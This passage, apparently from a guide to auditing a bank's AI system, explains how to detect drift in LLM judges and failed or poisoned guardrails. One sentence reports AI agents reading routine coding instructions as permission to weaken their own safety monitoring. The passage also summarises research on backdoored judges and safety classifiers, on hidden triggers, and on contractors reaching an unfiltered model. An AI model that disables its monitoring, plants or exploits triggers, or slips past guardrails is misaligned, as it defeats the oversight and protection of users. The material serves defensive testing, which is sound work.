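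Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured this effect by simulating 60 streams of scores from a judge that never changed. A common method is to run a z-test comparing the recent average with the baseline average after every new observation. At the 5% level, this produced a false alarm on 75% of the streams, and on 67% with a second dataset.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) avoids the problem with a method called testing by betting. A gambler starts with £1 and repeatedly bets that something has changed, at odds that would be fair if nothing had. Nobody can expect to make money from fair bets, so a large fortune is evidence of a change.

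For example, suppose the bank re-scores each of its 2,500 items once over several weeks. If nothing has changed, the next flip is equally likely to go either way. The gambler bets half the current fortune that each flip will be from fail to pass, so a correct bet multiplies the fortune by 1.5 and a wrong one by 0.5. These average to 1, so the bet is fair. After 17 correct bets and 5 wrong ones, the gambler has turned £1 into £1 × 1.5¹⁷ × 0.5⁵, or about £31.

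If all the bets are fair, the probability that the fortune will ever reach £20 is at most 1 in 20. Because of this result, known as Ville's inequality, the bank can check the fortune after every flip and raise an alarm at £20 with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long it continues. Statisticians call such a running fortune an e-process. Evidence accumulates more slowly this way than in a single planned test, which would give odds of 1 in 120 for the same 22 flips, compared with the gambler's 1 in 31.

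### Find what moved

Once chance is an unlikely explanation, the easiest step is to compare the stored hashes, including the hash of the code that reads the judge's verdicts. If someone has lowered the passing score, the bank can confirm the effect by applying the old and new thresholds to its stored scores.

The code that reads the judge's verdicts is easy to overlook. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of judges debate which of two replies was better. Accuracy rose by as much as 32 points between the first round and the last. But when the program couldn't read a first-round verdict, it recorded a vote for reply A. It didn't log how often this happened, so the researchers couldn't say how much of the gain came from the debate. If the bank's program treats an unreadable verdict as a pass, a small change in the judge's formatting could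 raise the pass rate even if the judge was no more lenient.

If the bank evaluates live conversations instead of a fixed test, the mix of questions can change as well. Suppose easy questions pass 95% of the time and hard ones 60%. If the share of easy questions grows from 60% to 70%, the overall pass rate rises from 81% to 84.5%, although the rate in each category stays the same. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that even an unchanged judge can agree less with people over time, because it receives new kinds of questions unlike those its developers checked it on.

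That leaves the assistant and the judge. To separate them, the bank can have both the old judge and the current judge score both the old replies and fresh replies to the same items. Suppose it does this for the 500 items that failed in the baseline run and finds these pass rates:

| | Old judge | Current judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old replies | 1% | 12% |
| Fresh replies | 2% | 13% |

Replacing the old judge with the current one adds 11 points, whether the replies are old or fresh. Replacing the old replies with fresh ones adds 1 point under either judge. So the judge accounts for 11 of the 12 points between the top left and the bottom right. The remaining point represents five replies, which could easily be chance. The top-left figure is 1% rather than zero because the old judge scored the old replies again, and a few passed the second time.

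The judge includes its model, prompt and settings, so the next step is to change these one at a time. If the old model with the current prompt also passes 12% of the old replies, the prompt is the cause.

The effects of changing the judge and changing the replies aren't always additive. Suppose the current judge passes 1% of the old replies but 40% of the fresh ones, while the old judge passes only 2% of the fresh ones. Neither change alone produces the high pass rate, so the fresh replies must contain something that only the current judge rewards. The cause may be innocent, such as a new rule in the judge's prompt that the assistant has also begun to follow. But a judge with a backdoor would produce the same pattern if the assistant had started to include the trigger in its replies.

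### When the old judge is gone

Often the bank can fill in only half the table because the provider has withdrawn the old judge. *OneDayAgent* (2026) describes such a case. The developers of a software agent scored a run in March with a Gemini model that was no longer available to them by July. When its successor scored the same saved run, the result fell from 80.39% to 77.27%. Since the agent's work was identical, the change of judge or randomness in the judging must have caused the difference. For example, the new judge checked that files existed, where the old one had relied on the agent's statements. Without the old judge, the developers couldn't find out how it would have scored their later runs.

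A second judge from a different company can help show whether the first has changed. Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, used Gemini and Claude to label whether answers endorsed a stereotype, and had both score 150 saved answers again a day later. Gemini withdrew 24 of its 75 endorsement labels and added none, while Claude withdrew none and added seven. The sample somewhat exaggerates Gemini's shift, because Ferrara chose half the answers for their endorsement labels, so chance would remove more labels than it added. A likely cause of the shift is that the program that sent requests to Gemini had updated itself and begun adding about 520 tokens of its own before each prompt. Ferrara then kept the program at one version and re-scored the affected comparisons on a single day.

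Nobody had attacked this judge or knowingly changed it. A bank that had stored only its own prompt and the judge's name would have seen no difference in either. The bank should keep the full request that reaches the judge, including anything other software adds.

### What ordinary judge updates do

New versions of a judge often score differently from old ones, in no predictable direction. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. They describe three kinds of change, each needing a different response.

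The newer Qwen model mostly just gave higher scores, by about 0.3 standard deviations. Adjusting the passing score may be enough to correct a shift like this. The newer Gemma model ranked the proposals differently. It scored the weakest third lower than its predecessor did and the strongest third higher, so no single adjustment could restore the old verdicts, and the affected items need new scores.

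In the third change, the newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, and when the researchers asked only for a list of defects, it listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones. But it could no longer turn those defects into a useful score. If that one score were above the bank's threshold, almost everything would pass. The right response is to stop using the judge for this task, although it still distinguished good work from bad in a separate test on computer code.

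Zhang and Yang propose checking a new judge with about 200 calls on human-labelled anchors before it scores anything important. On their anchors, the newer Gemma model looked 0.30 standard deviations stricter, but on a broader pool of proposals the measured difference was 0.11 and the true difference may have been zero. Because anchors can be misleading in this way, the bank's anchors should resemble the replies its judge normally scores.

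A smaller set may be enough to detect a large shift. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) found that all five version changes to judges of student essays made them more or less severe, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A school that switched judges between two years could mistake such a shift for a collapse in its students' writing. Re-scoring the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five changes, but detecting the smallest took about 100 essays.

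Sunkavalli also shows why the bank should compare average scores with human labels and not rely on correlation. The 12 judges' correlations with human scores lay between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores differed by as much as 219 points. A judge that adds two points to every reply's score will rank the replies in the same order but pass many more of them.

### Li's method for telling the system from the judge

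Li combined anchors with testing by betting to create a monitor that runs continuously. It reports one of three verdicts: "none", "system" or "judge".

The main part monitors the quality of a system's replies. A judge that is cheap to run scores every reply, and a stronger judge scores a sample of them (30% in the main experiments). A separate e-process tests for a fall in quality for each combination of topic and scoring scale. But if the stronger judge becomes stricter, scores will fall even when the replies are as good as before.

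The second part watches the strong judge. It uses 200 anchors, which play no part in the main monitor. After every five new replies, the current judge re-scores one anchor chosen at random. With all scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the monitor calculates

g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

so that 0.5 means exact agreement. Let *g₀* be the average of *g* over all the anchors when monitoring begins. It will differ from 0.5 if the judge has always been a little harsh or generous. One gambler then bets that the judge has become more lenient, and each new anchor multiplies the gambler's fortune by

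1 + λ × (g − g₀)

where λ sets the size of the bet. A second gambler bets that the judge has become stricter, using *g₀* − *g* instead. The monitor chooses λ from earlier results only, and keeps it low enough that the fortune can't become negative. If the judge hasn't changed, *g* averages *g₀* and the multiplier averages 1, so the bets are fair.

Suppose *g₀* is 0.52, λ is 1 and the judge now scores 0.06 higher, which raises the average *g* to 0.55. A typical multiplier is then 1.03 per anchor. One of Li's datasets, HelpSteer2, has five scoring scales, such as helpfulness and correctness, so there are ten gamblers. To keep the total chance of a false alarm below 10%, a gambler must reach a fortune of 100 before raising an alarm, which takes 156 anchors at this rate. Larger bets can reduce that number.

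The verdict is "none" if neither the anchors nor the main monitor triggers an alarm. It is "judge" if the anchors trigger one before the main monitor does, or within a set number of replies afterwards. If the main monitor triggers an alarm and the anchors don't follow within that period, the verdict is "system". The waiting period, 300 replies in the best configuration, gives the anchors time to respond when a changed judge has already triggered the main alarm.

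Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 replies, with the change coming after the first 300. In one test, a newer Gemini model silently replaced the strong judge and raised scores on most scales by 0.02 to 0.07. The monitor identified a change in the judge in all 60 runs on HelpSteer2, typically about 500 replies after it happened. On the other dataset, made up of summaries, it did so in 50 of 60 runs. The number of anchors mattered a great deal. With 50 anchors and re-scoring only every 20 replies, the monitor succeeded in just 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

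In the other main test, the same judge received a stricter prompt. This was harder because the lower scores also made the system seem worse. On HelpSteer2, the monitor correctly blamed the judge in 110 of 120 runs, including 60 in which the system had also changed. Li counts "judge" as the right verdict in those runs because a changed judge can't provide reliable evidence about the system. With a waiting period of only 50 replies, the monitor was correct in 91 of 120 runs. On the summaries, where the stricter prompt had a larger effect, it was correct in all 120.

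The anchor test gave false alarms on only 3% of the unchanged streams, compared with 75% and 67% for the z-test. On HelpSteer2, the full monitor identified only 41 of the 60 changes that affected the system alone. It missed 17 and wrongly attributed 2 to the judge. Running the monitor cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every reply.

Li's main monitor detects only falling scores, so a more lenient judge can't set it off. Li acknowledges that this partly explains why the monitor never attributed the lenient Gemini model's scores to a change in the system. The stricter prompt was the real test of whether the monitor could distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the system. A bank that wants to know why more replies are passing would need a main monitor that also detects rising scores, and Li's experiments don't show how often that version would misidentify the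 cause.

Li's simulations also differed from ordinary use in having an exact value for *g₀*. They used stored scores, so an unchanged judge always gave an anchor the same score. A live judge's scores vary, so if the bank scores each anchor only once at the start, *g₀* will be slightly wrong. The bets will then be slightly unfair, and over a long enough period the error can build up into a false alarm. Averaging several baseline runs would reduce the problem.

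### Poisoning a judge

Li studied judges that changed for every kind of reply. In *BADJUDGE*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied judges that learned from poisoned training data to give high scores to replies with a trigger. They imagined a developer who wants to win a comparison between models and whose own model includes the trigger in all its replies.

Their main judge was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which they trained on 100,000 examples to score replies from 1 to 5. The trigger was a rare word. With 1% of the training examples poisoned, the average score for replies with the trigger rose from 1.4 to 4.6, and 81.2% of them received the top score. Poisoning 10% of the examples had a similar effect on judges built from three different models:

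| Judge | Average score, clean judge | Average score, poisoned judge | Top scores, poisoned judge | Agreement on clean replies, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.51 | 4.90 | 93.8% | 42.5%, 45.0% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 1.53 | 4.81 | 90.0% | 27.5%, 27.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.45 | 4.69 | 78.8% | 36.3%, 36.3% |

The last column shows how often the judge gave the same score as another model, GPT-4o-mini, to replies without the trigger. Poisoning barely changed this rate. The test used only 80 prompts, so the standard error is about 5 points and the test could have missed a small decline. But a bank that checked the Mistral judge on these replies would have had no reason to think it had become worse.

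These results assume an attacker who can choose which training examples to poison and change their scores. An attacker who could change the scores of randomly chosen examples, as a dishonest annotator might, raised the Mistral judge's average to 2.96 with the same rare word. One who could only put the word into examples that already had top scores raised the average to 2.33. This weakest attack didn't raise the average when the trigger was a writing style or a sentence structure.

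Some of the poisoned judges also became worse at ordinary work. When the attacker used a sentence structure as the trigger and had full control of the data, agreement on clean replies fell from 42.5% to 25.0%. A judge trained to choose the better of two replies fell from 78.8% to 53.8%. Damage this large might well show up on anchors, even if none of them contained the trigger.

A second judge would also have been useful. The poisoned Mistral judge gave a set of replies an average score of 4.90. When Tong and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score the same replies, the average was 1.61. The bank could have an independent judge score a sample of accepted replies, then ask people to read the ones the two judges disagree on most. The bank wouldn't need to know the trigger, but the sample would have to include some replies that contained it.

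The researchers tried to repair the judge by model merging, which averages the weights of two models that started from the same original. They merged the judge that gives scores with the one that compares pairs. Although both were poisoned, merging them lowered the average score for replies with the rare word from 4.90 to 1.62 and the share of top scores from 93.8% to zero. It also raised agreement on clean replies from 45.0% to 53.8%. Training the poisoned scoring judge further on clean data lowered the average only to 2.79, and putting worked examples of good scoring in its prompt lowered it only to 4.65.

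Merging didn't help against the weakest attack, where the average went from 2.33 to 2.38 and agreement on clean replies fell from 55.0% to 35.0%. The bank would also need the weights of two suitable models, which it doesn't have if its judge runs on a provider's servers. Merging also doesn't reveal whether a judge was poisoned. The researchers could measure how well merging worked because they knew the trigger.

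### What anchors miss

In Li's method, only a change in the judge can move the anchor scores, but some changes leave them the same. If a poisoned judge gives its usual scores to every reply without the trigger, and no anchor contains the trigger, the anchor test won't detect the poisoning.

Even one anchor with the trigger would probably be too few for Li's monitor to detect the attack. Tong and colleagues' attack raised scores by about 3.4 points on a scale from 1 to 5, which is about 0.85 on Li's scale from 0 to 1. If one anchor in 200 had the trigger, the average anchor score would rise by about 0.004. The Gemini update raised most scores by at least five times as much, and Li's monitor still took about 500 replies to detect it.

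The monitor could also attribute a change to the wrong part. Suppose the trigger is a charity's name, and customers begin to mention it more often after a television appeal. A main monitor that looks for rising scores would raise an alarm while the anchors stayed the same, so the verdict would be "system" even though the assistant hadn't changed. Li notes a related weakness. The anchor test pools all topics, so it has less power to detect a judge that has changed on only one.

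Fresh human labels can cover conditions that a fixed set of anchors misses. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix collected about 300 new human ratings a week while testing judges of its recommendation messages. These ratings showed whether the judges still agreed with people as the catalogue changed. But if one reply in 1,000 contains a trigger, a random sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including at least one.

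The bank can improve its chances by choosing which replies people read. In the first example, the judge passed 17 replies that it used to reject, and a person could review them all in an hour. If most are still bad, the reviewer can compare them with similar replies that the judge still rejects to see what sets them apart. The bank should then add the 17 replies, with their human labels, to the anchor set so that later checks include whatever condition made the judge accept them.

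## Check that a guardrail still blocks what it should

The third sign Tirado lists is a guardrail that keeps running but stops producing the expected result. This is easy to miss because a guardrail that has stopped working looks much like one with nothing to block. The bank's guardrail should stop any reply that contains another customer's account number. If the bank sees few blocks this week, it has to check that the system sent every reply to the guardrail, that the guardrail returned a verdict on each one, that each verdict was right, and that the system acted on it.

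A dashboard that shows only the number of blocks does not separate these questions. Suppose the assistant writes 100,000 replies in a week. The guardrail receives 99,200 of them and returns a verdict on 98,900. It rejects 400, but the system stops only 390 of those. The dashboard shows 390 blocks and counts everything else as clean, including 1,100 replies that went out without a verdict and ten that went out even though the guardrail had rejected them.

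To notice this, the bank needs to record each step separately and compare the totals. The first total has to come from the assistant's own logs, since a guardrail can't count replies it never received.

### When the system skips the guardrail

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic has classifiers that should stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. In August 2026, the company disclosed that for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers didn't run on any traffic through the platforms where outside contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

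This was a fault, not an attack. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so the classifiers' own records didn't show the problem. To look for harm afterwards, Anthropic had a Claude model read every message people had sent. It flagged 1,197 conversations, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have similar gaps it didn't know about. One known-bad test prompt sent through the contractors' platform could have revealed this gap on the first day.

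In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors deliberately exploited a flaw to reach models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could reach Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which was running without the blocking classifiers.

A guardrail can also fail for only some of the content it should cover. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a rule that should keep Microsoft's Copilot Chat from using emails labelled confidential. In early 2026, Copilot used them anyway if they were in the Sent Items or Drafts folder. Customers reported the problem on 21 January, and in a notice dated 3 February Microsoft blamed an error in its code. Other folders seemed unaffected, so a company that tested the rule with a confidential message in its inbox would probably have found nothing wrong.

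The article describes a test of the rule in which its author sent a confidential message about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot refused to disclose the contents, but Microsoft's fix had arrived by then. The author hadn't noticed the fault until a reader mentioned it.

Other gaps are part of a product's design. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes an integration that filters prompts and replies but not documents or uploaded files. If the bank later lets customers upload bank statements, those files will go unscreened even though the filter hasn't changed.

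### When an error counts as permission

A guardrail is often a separate service, so it can crash, respond too slowly or return an error. When this happens, a system that fails closed holds the reply back, while one that fails open lets it through.

Several widely used products fail open. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its guardrails software says that if a check can't run, for example because its settings contain an invalid model name, the software reports no violation by default. A stricter setting makes it raise an error instead. Google Cloud's platform skips the Model Armor filter and continues with the request if the filter is unreachable or has an internal error.

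Microsoft describes similar behaviour in the content filter for its hosted models. If the filter is down or too slow, the request still completes with the usual success code. Only an error message in one of the response's fields shows that the filter didn't run. A program that checks only the code will treat the response as clean.

Failing open keeps a brief fault in the filter from stopping the whole service. The bank might accept a stoppage for payments but not for questions about opening hours. Either way, it should count the filter's errors. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* notes that a reply with no block signal doesn't prove that any screening took place, and recommends tracking skipped and failed checks separately from clean results.

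Gmail's incident on 24 January 2026 is a good example of failing open visibly. According to Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026), an overload caused spam checks to fail at high rates for 4 hours and 53 minutes. Gmail still delivered the mail, but added a banner to affected messages warning that it hadn't scanned them. Automated monitoring alerted engineers ten minutes after the problem started.

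The credit-reporting company Equifax had no such warning in 2017, when attackers stole the personal data of about 148 million people. A device meant to inspect network traffic had an expired security certificate and let the traffic through uninspected. Fortune (2018), citing a US government audit, reports that the inspection system hadn't worked for 10 months and that the attack went unnoticed for 76 days. Sectigo's *Equifax Data Breach Revealed to Be Due to Unknown Certificate Expiration* quotes a congressional report that says the inspection failure lasted 19 months. When Equifax renewed the certificate, it noticed suspicious traffic immediately. The expired certificate was an ordinary fault that hid a real attack, so finding a fault is no reason to stop investigating.

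### When the verdict changes or has no effect

A guardrail can check every reply and still let more through than before. The simplest cause is a changed threshold. Microsoft's filter sorts content into four severity levels: safe, low, medium and high. If someone changes the setting from "block medium and high" to "block high only", the filter will still stop the worst content, so a test with an extreme example will still succeed. The bank therefore needs some known-bad tests whose content is only just severe enough to block.

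The bank should also store the guardrail's scores, not just its verdicts. If a test gets the same score as last month but a different verdict, someone has probably changed the threshold. If the score itself has changed, the bank should look at the classifier and at what the system sends to it.

Google Cloud lets an organisation set a minimum level of protection for a whole project, but the settings in an individual request override it. A developer or an attacker could therefore weaken the filter for one application without changing the project's settings, and the hash of those settings would still match.

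The supplier may also replace the classifier, and the change is especially likely to go unnoticed if the bank's guardrail uses the "latest" version rather than a fixed one. A customer at LG Electronics may have noticed such a change in January 2026. In *Content Filter Severity Downgrade*, Lee (2026) reported that Microsoft's filter used to block certain messages as highly violent but now rated them low and let them through, although LG hadn't changed its settings. A moderator supplied filter settings that blocked sensitive prompts and recorded the case as resolved. The public exchange doesn't explain why the ratings fell, and nothing in it points to an attack.

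Sometimes a guardrail correctly flags content but nothing blocks it. Databricks lets customers set each guardrail to act on what it detects or only log it. Google Cloud's project-wide protection starts in an inspection mode that doesn't block anything, and customers have to turn blocking on. These modes are useful for testing a new filter, but if someone forgets to turn blocking on, or an attacker turns it off, violations will keep appearing in the log while the content gets through.

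The guardrail can also act too late. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor*, which describes a plugin that connects applications to Google's filter, warns that when a reply arrives piece by piece, unsafe text may appear briefly before the plugin cuts it off. If that text includes an account number, the number has leaked even if it was on a customer's screen for only two seconds.

The same symptom can appear without poisoning. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

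### Why the number of blocks is ambiguous

Lee's two example messages, one asking for the latest IT news and the other for news about Yemen, both look harmless. If they were typical, the filter had been blocking too much, and the fall in blocks was an improvement. The number of blocks alone isn't enough to tell whether the filter improved, because it also depends on what people send.

Let *N* be the number of messages and *h* the share that are harmful. Let *m* be the miss rate, the share of harmful messages that the filter lets through, and *f* the false-block rate, the share of harmless messages that it blocks. Then

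blocks = N × [h × (1 − m) + (1 − h) × f]

Suppose the bank also filters incoming messages, and receives 100,000 a week. Very different situations can produce the same number of blocks:

| | Harmful messages | Miss rate | False-block rate | Blocks | Expected misses in 60 known-bad tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 400 | 5% | 0.02% | about 400 | 3 |
| Fewer attacks | 190 | 5% | 0.02% | about 200 | 3 |
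| Filter misses more | 400 | 55% | 0.02% | about 200 | 33 |
| Filter misses more and over-blocks | 400 | 55% | 0.22% | about 400 | 33 |

Blocks fall by half in both the second and third rows. In the second row the bank has less to worry about, but in the third more than half of the harmful messages get through. The last row is worse for anyone who relies on the count, because the guardrail blocks enough extra harmless messages to make up for the harmful ones it misses, and the total stays normal.

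The final column separates the cases. The bank knows in advance that each known-bad test is harmful, so the result doesn't depend on how many attackers wrote in that week. With a miss rate of 5%, the bank would expect about 3 misses in 60 tests, with a standard deviation of about 1.7, so 33 misses are very unlikely to be chance.

### Send the tests through the live path

A known-bad test has to take the same route as a real message. Chooi (2023), in *Why content filtering for chinese not working for OpenAI chat api*, reported that a harmful message triggered Microsoft's filter in the supplier's playground, a web page for trying out models, but passed as safe when a program sent it with identical settings. A company that tested only in the playground would have missed this failure.

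The bank should therefore list every route to the assistant and send tests through each one, including the website, the phone app, the staff version and any platform that contractors use. If a route bypasses the guardrail completely, its miss rate is 100%, so one test is enough to show it.

The test also has to reach the guardrail. If the bank asks the assistant for another customer's account number, the assistant may refuse before the guardrail has anything to check. The guardrail could have been off for months, and this test wouldn't reveal it. A better test is to have the assistant repeat an invented account number, which it has no reason to withhold but the guardrail should catch. Because the number is invented, nothing real leaks if the guardrail fails. The bank should then look for the guardrail's own signal in the response. For example, when Model Armor blocks a prompt, the response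 includes a field that names Model Armor as the reason.

The timing of tests matters when a guardrail fails only some of the time. If the filter becomes too slow on weekday afternoons and the system fails open, 300 tests on a Sunday night won't reveal it. The bank would do better to spread the tests over the week. At one test an hour, it would send four or five during a fault as long as Gmail's.

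### How many tests are enough

If a guardrail misses a share *m* of harmful inputs, and the tests are independent, the probability that it blocks all *n* of them is

(1 − m)ⁿ

If the guardrail misses 5% of what it should block, ten tests have only a 40% chance of revealing at least one miss. With 59 tests, the probability of no misses is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, so the bank has a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

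Suppose the guardrail blocks all 300 tests. If its true miss rate is 1%, the same formula gives this a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and a higher miss rate would make it less likely. The bank can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. In general, *n* tests without a miss put this upper limit at about 3/*n*, so the bank would need about 3,000 tests without a miss to bring it down to 0.1%. If it sees one miss in 300 tests, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

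These limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test set. If all 300 tests are rewordings of one request, they give good evidence about that request and very little about anything else. If none of the tests contains a poisoned guardrail's trigger, they also can't put a limit on how often the guardrail misses attacks that do contain it.

Most classifiers miss a few tests even when they are sound, so the bank should compare each result with its baseline. As with the judge, the most useful tests are those whose results never vary. If the guardrail lets through a test it has always blocked, the bank should repeat the test at once and check whether the guardrail ran.

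### What a poisoned safety classifier does

In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) poisoned 1% of the data used to further train Llama Guard 4, Meta's 12-billion-parameter safety classifier. The classifier then missed up to 96% of harmful requests that contained a concept they had chosen. With a second concept, references to Harry Potter, it missed 87%, compared with 6% for a classifier trained on clean data. Each rate comes from 100 harmful requests, so it could be off by several percentage points, but the difference is far too large to be chance.

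The trigger didn't have to be an exact phrase. When the researchers replaced one trigger with a related phrase that never appeared in the training data, the miss rate was 98%, so a blocklist of known triggers would offer little protection. The effect was weaker on some other inputs, such as one type of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety measures), where the Harry Potter references raised the miss rate from zero to 55%. Tong and colleagues also poisoned models that judge toxicity, so the danger isn't specific to this classifier.

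Ordinary checks might well have shown nothing wrong. Huang and colleagues trained their classifiers until they reached at least 90% accuracy on validation data for each type of jailbreak, so an owner who required 90% would have deployed the poisoned classifier. The number of blocked requests wouldn't necessarily have fallen either. If the people who know the trigger are new attackers, their requests add to the traffic but not to the blocks, and the filter still stops other attackers.

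Known-bad tests would have helped only if some of them contained the concept and the owner looked at those separately. Suppose the bank sends 300 tests, three of which mention Harry Potter. If a sound filter misses 6% of all tests, the bank should expect 18 misses. If poisoning raises the miss rate to 87% for the three Harry Potter tests alone, it adds about 2.4 misses to the total, which is less than the total's standard deviation of about 4.

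A sound filter would miss all three tests only about once in 4,600 runs, while the poisoned filter would miss all three about two-thirds of the time. If the bank runs three tests on each of 100 topics, a sound filter has 100 chances to produce this result, but the probability that it would do so on any topic is still only about 2%. The bank should therefore spread its tests over many topics, styles and formats and report the misses for each. It doesn't need to suspect a particular topic in advance, but its tests must include that topic.

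A guardrail needs a separate baseline for each language it covers. Microsoft trained and tested its filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in eight languages, and advises customers to do their own testing. A guardrail that works well in English may always have been weak in Polish, so without a Polish baseline, testers can't tell whether it has become worse.

### Test harmless inputs too

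Poisoning can also make a guardrail block too much. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training data to make the classifier reject harmless questions in a chosen format. When the target was HTML, the code for web pages, the classifier blocked 100% of the questions in that format and less than 0.3% in any other format they tried. A classifier trained on clean data blocked almost none in any format.

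Limiting the blocking to one subject was harder. When the researchers targeted five subjects in turn, the classifier blocked an average of 78% of harmless questions on the target subject, and as many as 98% for professional law. It also blocked an average of 4.7% of questions on other subjects. An owner who tested it with a general set of harmless questions would probably have noticed, because it normally blocked almost none of them.

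An attacker might poison a guardrail to deny a service to one group of users, or to people who ask about a rival's product. Huang and colleagues point out that an owner who sees too many of these false blocks may also raise the filter's threshold to restore the service, and the filter will then miss more real attacks.

Known-bad tests can't detect over-blocking, because a filter that blocks everything passes all of them. The bank should send harmless tests through the same routes and report the results by topic and format. A few harmless questions on each topic are enough to find a topic that the filter almost always blocks. Detecting a small rise in false blocks across all topics takes many more questions, because at the 0.22% false-block rate in the last row of the table, the bank would expect only about two blocks in 1,000 harmless tests.

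### Keep some tests fresh

A guardrail can get better at passing a particular set of tests without getting better at blocking other harmful requests. Suppose the bank's developers respond to each missed test by adding its wording to a blocklist. After a few months, the guardrail may block all 300 tests but still miss 20% of similar requests that are worded differently. The arithmetic would then give the bank false confidence, because the tests would no longer be a fair sample of harmful requests. Someone could also hide a weakened guardrail by making sure it still blocked the known tests.

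The bank therefore needs a fixed set of tests, to compare this month with last month, and a fresh set that the developers haven't seen, to check whether the guardrail still works on requests it wasn't adjusted for. With 60 fresh tests and a true miss rate of 20%, the bank should expect about 12 misses, even if the fixed set shows none.

After the bank uses a fresh set, it can add those tests to the fixed set and write new ones. Good sources include real attacks that got past the guardrail and harmful replies that people find when they review a judge's decisions. The bank should also write harmless counterparts, such as a customer asking how to report a stolen card to pair with a thief asking how to use one. If the guardrail starts to block both, it has probably learned to react to the subject rather than the harm. The people who can change the guardrail shouldn't be able to read the next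 fresh set before the bank runs it.

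## Test for hidden triggers by varying the input

Anchors and known-bad tests can miss a backdoor if none of them contains the trigger. In a paired test, the tester searches for the trigger by sending two versions of the same request that differ in one condition, such as the date or a name, and comparing how often each version produces the unwanted behaviour.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* that changing one word in a prompt can expose harmful behavior. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and then asked it questions unrelated to cooking. The model never gave a harmful answer when the user was bored on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

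### Keep everything else the same

Suppose the bank sends its assistant 100 requests for help with a payment, first as they are and then with a charity's name added. Adding the name changes 14 sound replies into recommendations for the fraudulent payment service, and one reply changes the other way. The bank can use McNemar's test here, as it did to compare two runs of an evaluation. If the name made no difference, 14 or more of the 15 changes would be towards the fraudulent service in only about one in 2,000 tests.

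The bank has to decide in advance which specific behaviour to count, such as recommending an unapproved service, leaving out a security warning or letting a harmful message through. Almost any two replies differ in wording, so a test for any difference would flag almost every pair.

The comparison also needs a control. Adding a charity's name makes the request longer and changes its subject, and either of these could affect the reply. If the bank tries three other charity names of similar length, and only the original name changes the replies, that particular name is the likely cause.

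A few requests are enough to detect a strong trigger. Suppose the unwanted behaviour normally appears in 1% of replies, and the bank tests each condition on ten requests and investigates any that produces the behaviour at least twice. This test will almost certainly detect a trigger that works 60% of the time, and a harmless condition will cause a false alarm in about one of 230 such tests. But a trigger that works only 15% of the time has a 46% chance of being detected. The bank can therefore screen many conditions with ten requests each and repeat the suspicious ones on 100 new requests, but it will miss some weak triggers.

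A large test of a real model shows how hard weak effects are to interpret. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike gave the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks, each in 121 versions that differed only in how they described the customer, for example as a financial institution in Taiwan. It ran each version five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when no customer was described, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

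Each of these figures comes from 250 programs. If the programs were independent, the difference would be about 2.2 standard errors, and chance alone should produce one or two differences that large among 120 comparisons. The pattern is more convincing than any single figure because the less secure code was associated with subjects politically sensitive in China, such as Tibet, the Uyghurs and the religious movement Falun Gong. DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always accepted such requests.

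CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that political training gave the model negative associations with these groups, which affected its work for them. So a paired test can find a real and harmful condition that nobody planted.

### Choose conditions from the system's own surroundings

A general benchmark rarely includes the names, documents and customers that a particular system deals with, so it can miss a trigger that depends on them. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a post for the security company AISLE, Mada fine-tuned five open code-repair models to add an unwanted but harmless line whenever the code came from Linux. All five added the line in every one of 613 Linux tests and in none of 328 others, which included other operating systems. They also fixed the original bug every time.

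The trigger for this backdoor was Linux code rather than a secret word. The models recognised it from file names and coding style, including in files that weren't in their training data. A company that tested such a model only on its website code would miss the backdoor, but a single Linux file would reveal the extra line. Mada advises testing in the contexts an attacker would most want to target. AISLE sells a security product that can run with open models, so it benefits from concern about poisoned models, but the advice takes little effort to follow.

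For the bank, those contexts are the ones where money or private data is at stake. It could begin with comparisons like these:

| Condition | Versions of the same request |
|---|---|
| Date | Last year's date, today's date and next year's date |
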